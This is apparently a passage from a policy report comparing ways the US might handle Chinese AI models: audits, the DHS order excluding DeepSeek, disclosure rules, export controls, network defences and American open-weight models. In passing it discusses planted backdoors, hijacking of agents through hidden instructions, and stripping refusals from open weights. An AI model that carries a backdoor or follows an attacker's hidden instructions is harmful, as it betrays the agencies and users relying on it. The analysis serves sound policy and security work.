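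Biden tried to fix this by ordering checks on the attestations. Suppliers would send them to CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, with supporting records. CISA would verify that every form was complete and test a sample against the records. The government would publish the results with the supplier's name, and the order encouraged officials to refer failed attestations to the Attorney General, which would have made it risky to sign a false one.

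The scheme never started because President Trump cancelled it before the contract rules changed. The original order gave officials until about the middle of June 2025 to begin changing those rules. Early that month Trump signed a new order that removed both the criticism of suppliers and the new checks, as the Federal Register shows. He kept the work on technical guidance, so suppliers would still receive better advice on secure development. In January 2026 the budget office also withdrew the general requirement for attestations and left each agency to decide whether to ask for them.

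Nobody appears to have shown that the attestations prevented breaches. This would be hard to show because the requirement applied to federal suppliers in general, which left no obvious group of similar companies for comparison. A lower breach rate among early signers would also prove little, since companies that already worked carefully would have found the form easiest to sign. The forms may still have helped, because an executive who has to sign a statement may question the engineers more closely first. But the government's own complaint suggests that signatures alone did not change enough.

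This precedent is the closest to current American AI law. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but does not require anyone independent to check that they do. An unchecked AI bill of materials would have the same weakness. Finding the right person to sign one for an open-weight model would also be difficult. Alibaba does not sell Qwen to the hotel chain, so the chain would have to make statements about training that it did not witness.

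### When inspection changed conduct

The four cases gave inspectors very different kinds of power and access.

| Case | Source of power | What inspectors saw | What changed | What did not change, or remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei in Britain | Permission to stay in phone networks | Source code and equipment | Huawei fixed reported flaws | Overall engineering quality |
| Chinese accounting firms | Threat to clients' New York listings | Complete audit records | China opened the records | Whether later audits improved |
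| DeepSeek in South Korea | Privacy law, severe past penalties, app-store access | Network traffic and company documents | New privacy controls; transfers of prompts to Volcano stopped | Whether Volcano deleted old prompts |
| US software suppliers | Federal contracts | Signed statements | Suppliers filed forms | Some left known flaws in place |

Suppliers cooperated most readily when they had something to lose. The Chinese accounting firms are the clearest example, because the same authorities refused full access before the threat of delisting and granted it afterwards. DeepSeek's conduct in South Korea and Europe also fits this pattern, though less clearly. It had little to lose by disappointing European regulators, since its downloads grew by 960% in the nine months after it released R1, and much of its use was in China, Russia and other countries where those regulators have no authority.

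But needing the market was not enough to make suppliers more secure. Huawei wanted to stay in Britain, yet its engineering did not improve overall. Some American software companies that wanted federal contracts signed the form without fixing the flaws in their software. In both cases, suppliers could keep their customers while changing less than the government wanted.

A rough way to predict a supplier's response is to compare what it would lose by refusing with what it would lose by agreeing. It has a commercial reason to comply if:

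**chance of losing the market × value of the market > cost of complying**

DeepSeek's cooperation over privacy settings is weak evidence that it would let inspectors search its training data for a backdoor, because a search could cost it far more. As an invented example, suppose a market is worth $50 million to a developer, and refusing a regulator's demand carries an 80% chance of losing it. The expected loss from refusing is $40 million. Translating a privacy policy and adding an opt-out might cost $1 million, so the developer would comply. But it would refuse to open its training records if doing so might expose trade secrets, or evidence that it distilled American models, and cost it $200 million.

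The formula also helps explain what happened in Europe. The EU market was probably worth more to DeepSeek than South Korea's, but DeepSeek had little chance of losing it as long as Apple and Google kept the app in their German stores. A regulator can raise that chance by acting through a company under its authority, as Congress did through the stock exchanges.

Inspections also achieved more when they led to demands for specific changes that an outsider could check. Huawei repaired particular vulnerabilities, and DeepSeek appointed a representative and changed its settings. Requests for better engineering in general, or for proof that a company in China had deleted its files, achieved much less. An AI audit is therefore more likely to succeed if it ends in an order to fix one reproducible hijacking attack than if it ends in an order to make the model secure.

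Open weights weaken the leverage behind these inspections. When Britain told phone companies to stop buying from Huawei, Huawei lost sales. If an American agency told companies to stop downloading Qwen, Alibaba would lose users who had paid it nothing. It would also lose influence and perhaps future customers, which may be why it publishes the weights, but the loss would be smaller and slower than Huawei's.

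Some developers have begun to give foreign regulators leverage over them. Kimi K3's licence requires large cloud companies to sign separate agreements with Moonshot, which presumably expects to earn money from them. An American rule could forbid cloud companies to sign these agreements until Moonshot had answered an inspector's questions. Moonshot would then have a reason to answer, at least while the American income was worth the burden of answering.

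## How audits compare with bans, disclosure and export controls

A government can refuse to use a foreign developer's products even if it cannot make the developer answer an inspector's questions. The United States did this with DeepSeek in 2026, and it has also considered making companies publish which Chinese models they use. The United States and China have both tried to control which AI technology leaves their countries. None of these steps requires testing models, so they are quicker than audits but leave officials unable to tell a sound model from a weak one.

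### The order against DeepSeek

Until the summer of 2026, federal restrictions on DeepSeek were piecemeal. *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies* (Farrell, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had banned it from government devices and the Navy had told its members not to use it. In March, Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026) noted that DeepSeek had no supply-chain-risk label, although the Pentagon was applying one to Anthropic.

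The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) then ordered all federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove the ones they had. The order's cover gives its release date as July 24, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026), but the Federal Register did not publish it until October 20. *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) dates the letter from Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin to June 26.

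The legal basis is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which created a council of officials to review suppliers that might endanger national security. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that the council accepts referrals from inside and outside the government, reviews public and non-public information, and can recommend exclusion or removal. DHS then decides for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence agencies and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies. The first order, issued in 2025, barred the Swiss cybersecurity company Acronis from intelligence agencies' purchases.

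The council can apparently make its recommendation from documents alone, and the published case against DeepSeek consists mostly of documents about its hosted service. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) summarises the notice's reasons, which centre on the worry that Chinese officials could obtain what government employees type into the service. The sources include DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House committee report and a security analysis of the company's iPhone app.

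DHS's only statement about the models themselves was that they "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". An agency has to delete DeepSeek's weights even if it runs them on a disconnected server.

This breadth is defensible for hidden behaviour, because no available test can rule out a backdoor in a model as large as DeepSeek's. Removing the model therefore protects an agency better than auditing it would. The order is much less precise against weaknesses that testers can measure. Johnson points out that it names no other Chinese model, so an agency could comply by switching to Kimi, and CAISI's evaluations of Kimi did not cover hijacking. If the old model followed 5% of an attacker's hidden instructions and the replacement followed 8%, complying with the order would make the agency easier to attack.

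The order's reach is also limited. It doesn't apply to national security systems, though a separate law bans DeepSeek from those systems in intelligence agencies. American businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The order therefore has no effect on an attacker who downloads the model.

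### Exceptions and Beijing's reply

An agency had 60 days from the order to request an exception in writing. The request had to give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical function, and describe any alternative protections. CISA, part of DHS, approves or rejects each request.

Bot Mutiny notes that the notice does not explain how to count the 60 days. If the count began on July 24, the deadline was September 22, four weeks before the Federal Register published the order. Agencies presumably received their copies in July, but a supplier that first read about the order in October would have been too late to ask its customer to seek an exception. The deadline was also tight for the agencies if replacing a model takes them close to the six months DoorDash estimated.

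A ban's exceptions also affect whether the government can audit the banned models. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, a civilian agency, so the DHS order, read literally, covers the copies of DeepSeek's models that CAISI runs for its tests. The separate ban for intelligence agencies includes exceptions for national security and research, according to ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws. The DHS order apparently has no such standing exception, so CAISI would have to request one to continue its tests. If a ban prevented the government from studying a product, the government could not learn whether later versions had improved.

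Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised to protect Chinese companies' rights. Her complaint has some merit for the weights, since DHS cited malware only as a possibility, but much less for the hosted service, because the South Korean investigation had already found DeepSeek sending users' prompts to another company without their consent. South Korea also restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025, so the concern does not come only from American rivalry with China.

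### Complying without knowing a product's ancestry

The hardest part of the order to follow is its extension to "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". This clearly covers R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1, the versions of DeepSeek-R1 that Perplexity and Microsoft retrained, even though both publishers are American. Beyond such cases the wording is vague. The BBC, in a report reproduced in Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026), asks whether "developed using" covers only products that send requests to a DeepSeek model or also any app whose programmer used DeepSeek to help with the code.

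Government contractors have faced a similar question since the Acronis order. PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins Acronis Order and What It Means for Federal Contractors* explains that a standard contract clause forbids them to supply an excluded company's products or use them in performing the contract, and requires them to keep checking a federal website for new orders. The National Law Review says the rules don't make clear what counts as "use", and advises contractors to make a "reasonable inquiry" into what they sell and use. A search of purchasing records would turn up most Acronis products, but it could miss DeepSeek's models, because DeepSeek gives the weights away and a supplier may have no invoice for them.

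An agency could block DeepSeek's addresses on its network, which would stop the app and direct requests to DeepSeek's servers. It could also compare model files on its machines with the files DeepSeek has published, and use an ancestry test to look for altered copies. These steps would not find a DeepSeek model that a supplier runs in an American data centre under another name. To find one, the agency would have to ask the supplier, who may not know.

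Suppose 20 of an agency's products contain a DeepSeek model. Five contact DeepSeek's servers, five name the model, and ten run it unlabelled on suppliers' machines. Blocking addresses and reading labels would find the first ten. If the agency asks the suppliers of the other ten, and six know what they are running and answer honestly, it finds 16 of the 20 and unknowingly breaks the order with the remaining four.

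The BBC also warned that agencies could use DeepSeek by accident through gateways such as OpenRouter. The OpenRouter statement it quoted doesn't quite support this, because it describes choosing the best provider for "your model", meaning a host for a model the customer has already picked. A gateway that also picks the model could lead to accidental use, and an agency can prevent this by allowing only named models.

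The most workable reading would cover products that call a DeepSeek model or contain weights derived from one. It would exclude code that someone merely wrote with DeepSeek's help, because running that code doesn't send prompts to the model. The code may have security flaws, but an agency can look for those in any code, and no one can reliably tell which model helped write it.

A ban on products built with DeepSeek needs the same provenance records as an audit, because a retrained copy of DeepSeek may look like any other model. DHS's procurement rules list exclusion orders alongside older bans on TikTok, the Russian security company Kaspersky and certain Chinese telecommunications equipment, according to a DHS summary. Those older bans mostly cover things an inspector can recognise, such as a camera or an app.

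### Publishing which companies use Chinese models

Disclosure would apply to the private companies that the DeepSeek order does not cover. In November 2026, three people told Reuters that the Treasury Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had discussed requiring American companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* gives Airbnb as an example of a company the rule would cover, and The Jerusalem Post adds DoorDash. Officials hoped to discourage the use of Chinese models without new restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.

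Under a disclosure rule, Airbnb might post a notice that its customer-service agent uses Qwen. A guest would learn which country the developer is from, but not where the model runs, which bookings it can open or whether anyone has tried to hijack it. A startup that sends its source code to a server in Hangzhou could post almost the same notice, although its data is far more exposed. The rule would not require either company to test anything.

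A disclosure rule would reward companies for not looking closely at where their models came from. If the rule covered only models with a Chinese publisher, a company could omit Anysphere's Composer 2 and NVIDIA's Qwen-based Nemotron models from the disclosure on its website. If it covered every descendant of a Chinese model, honest companies would have to trace ancestry that their suppliers may not have recorded, while careless ones could say they knew of none.

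Attackers could also use the notices. An attacker who knows that a company's agent runs on Qwen can download Qwen and practise hijacking it in private before attacking the company. The added risk is modest, since the House committees have already publicly named Airbnb's model and a skilled attacker can often guess a model from its answers. But it is a reason to pair disclosure with a duty to limit what the agent can do.

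Nobody has measured whether such notices would change what companies buy. The closest evidence comes from the House investigation. Months after it began, Airbnb was still using Qwen but stressed how little it relied on Chinese models. This suggests publicity affects how a company describes its models more than which ones it chooses. Still, customers are more likely to see a notice on Airbnb's website than a letter from a congressional committee.

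Disclosure would be more useful if every company had to publish which base model it uses, the country where the model runs, the kinds of records the model can open and the date of its last independent test. Someone who discovered a flaw in Qwen could warn the companies using it. Regulators would know which companies to inspect first, and an agency trying to comply with the DeepSeek order could look up which models its suppliers use. These facts matter just as much for American models, but publishing them would not serve the officials' aim of shaming companies out of using Chinese ones.

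### Where export controls can work

Export controls restrict what leaves a country, so they do little about a foreign model that has already arrived. Joe Khawam has argued that they work only at certain points. The likely points are chip shipments, which a government can stop, and hosted models, where it can order the company to cut off foreign users or keep the weights private. Such an order comes too late once the weights are public.

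The June 12 directive cut off access to Anthropic's hosted models, but the US government could not have cut off access to GLM-5.2 because its weights are openly available. Export controls on American models can therefore only delay misuse until an equally capable open-weight model appears.

American officials have also considered using the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. The list requires a licence to send controlled American goods, software or technology to a listed company, but doesn't directly prohibit receiving anything from it. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the department examined adding several Chinese AI laboratories in 2025, but overstates the effect of a listing by describing it as a way to block American access to their technology. The department listed Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, in January 2025, and Americans could still download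 its GLM-5.2 model or buy access to it through OpenRouter 17 months later.

A listing can still hurt a developer by making it harder to buy American chips, and it may deter cautious customers. But governments trade such measures away in negotiations. An interagency committee approved DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies for the list in 2025, but the administration delayed listing them to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to Aaj TV's *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms* (2026). Five weeks after that story appeared, DHS issued its order to civilian agencies. Washington evidently found it easier to stop using DeepSeek in its own offices than to restrict the company's trade.

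In October 2026, China announced its own draft limits on exporting the weights of frontier models. Their effect will depend largely on whether the final rules treat posting a file on Hugging Face as an export. Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, after the draft was announced.

If Beijing did stop such releases, the effects on American security would be mixed. Attackers would have fewer strong models to download, a result no American audit law can achieve. But American companies that wanted the newest Chinese models would have to send their prompts to hosted services, perhaps on servers in China. Companies that kept using older copies would get no more updates, so flaws discovered later would remain unless the companies fixed them on their own.

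A Chinese export limit would also deny American inspectors access to model weights. CAISI could run only partial tests, like those it ran on Kimi K3 before that model's weights came out. Inspectors could not search a model's activations for backdoors without the developer's help. The limit could therefore reduce misuse while making data exposure more common and hidden behaviour harder to find.

### Stronger networks and American open models

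The DeepSeek order requires agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. Until they have done so, Mullin encouraged but did not require them to monitor traffic entering and leaving their networks, keep better logs, control the removal of data and flag unusual activity. These measures are useful beyond DeepSeek because they would also help against a hijacked Claude agent or a thief with a stolen password, and an agency can take them without knowing what any model was derived from.

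Network defences are the measure most likely to reduce misuse, since the NCSC judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. They cannot correct a misleading summary or a flaw in code that an agency has chosen to install, so they complement tests of the model. A hospital with a limited budget should probably fix its network first, because attackers already exploit unpatched servers, while nobody has yet found a state-planted backdoor in a released model.

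American open-weight models would give companies an alternative to Qwen and DeepSeek that they could run and adapt themselves. This could work where bans and disclosure struggle, because a company that switches to save money does so without a regulator forcing it. But the American models would have to compete on price. If Bresnick is right that cost and ease of adaptation drive the use of Chinese models, an American model that costs three times as much to run will attract few of those companies, even if it scores well on security.

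American open-weight models would most clearly improve security by reducing dependence on Chinese developers and the risk of deliberate sabotage. Beijing could not order changes to the next version, and an American court could demand the developer's training records, which would also make audits more informative. But an American company could still publish a model that is easy to hijack. Anyone could also remove the refusals from an American open-weight model as easily as from a Chinese one, so more of these models would not reduce misuse and might add to it.

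The base model used to build such models also needs checking, because a Nemotron model built on Qwen would offer little protection if Qwen had been sabotaged during its original training.

### The measures and the five pathways

In the table, "measured" means somebody has tested or observed at least part of the effect. "Inferred" means the effect follows from how the policy works or from a comparable case, and "absent" means there is no useful evidence either way. The measured entries record what tests found or what a company changed, not how much harm was prevented.

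| Measure | Data exposure | Hidden behaviour | Exploitable weakness | Misuse | Dependence or influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Measured: DeepSeek stopped some transfers after South Korea investigated | Measured: tests find many planted backdoors in small models, few in large ones | Measured: tests find weaknesses; inferred: some developers fix them | Inferred: can improve hosts' filters but not downloaded copies | Measured: tests find political slant; absent: effect on dependence |
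| Exclusion from federal agencies | Inferred: keeps prompts off DeepSeek's servers | Inferred: protects even where tests fail | Absent: depends on the replacement | Inferred: no effect on attackers | Inferred: ends reliance on one company |
| Disclosure by companies | Inferred: little effect unless notices say where models run | Inferred: shows whom to warn about a flaw | Inferred: helps with warnings but also helps attackers | Inferred: no effect | Absent: nobody knows whether companies would switch |
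| American export controls | Inferred: little effect | Inferred: little effect | Inferred: little effect | Inferred: delay access to closed models | Inferred: may push customers towards Chinese models |
| Chinese limits on exporting weights | Inferred: worse if users move to services in China | Inferred: harder to find without the weights | Inferred: harder to test and repair | Inferred: fewer strong models to download | Inferred: worse if updates stop |
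| Network security | Inferred: blocks many routes out | Inferred: limits the damage | Inferred: limits the damage | Inferred from real attacks: prevents most of them | Inferred: no effect |
| American open-weight models | Inferred: no change for companies already using their own servers | Inferred: less risk of foreign sabotage if the base is also American | Absent: depends on the model | Inferred: no reduction, possibly an increase | Inferred: less foreign dependence if the price is competitive |
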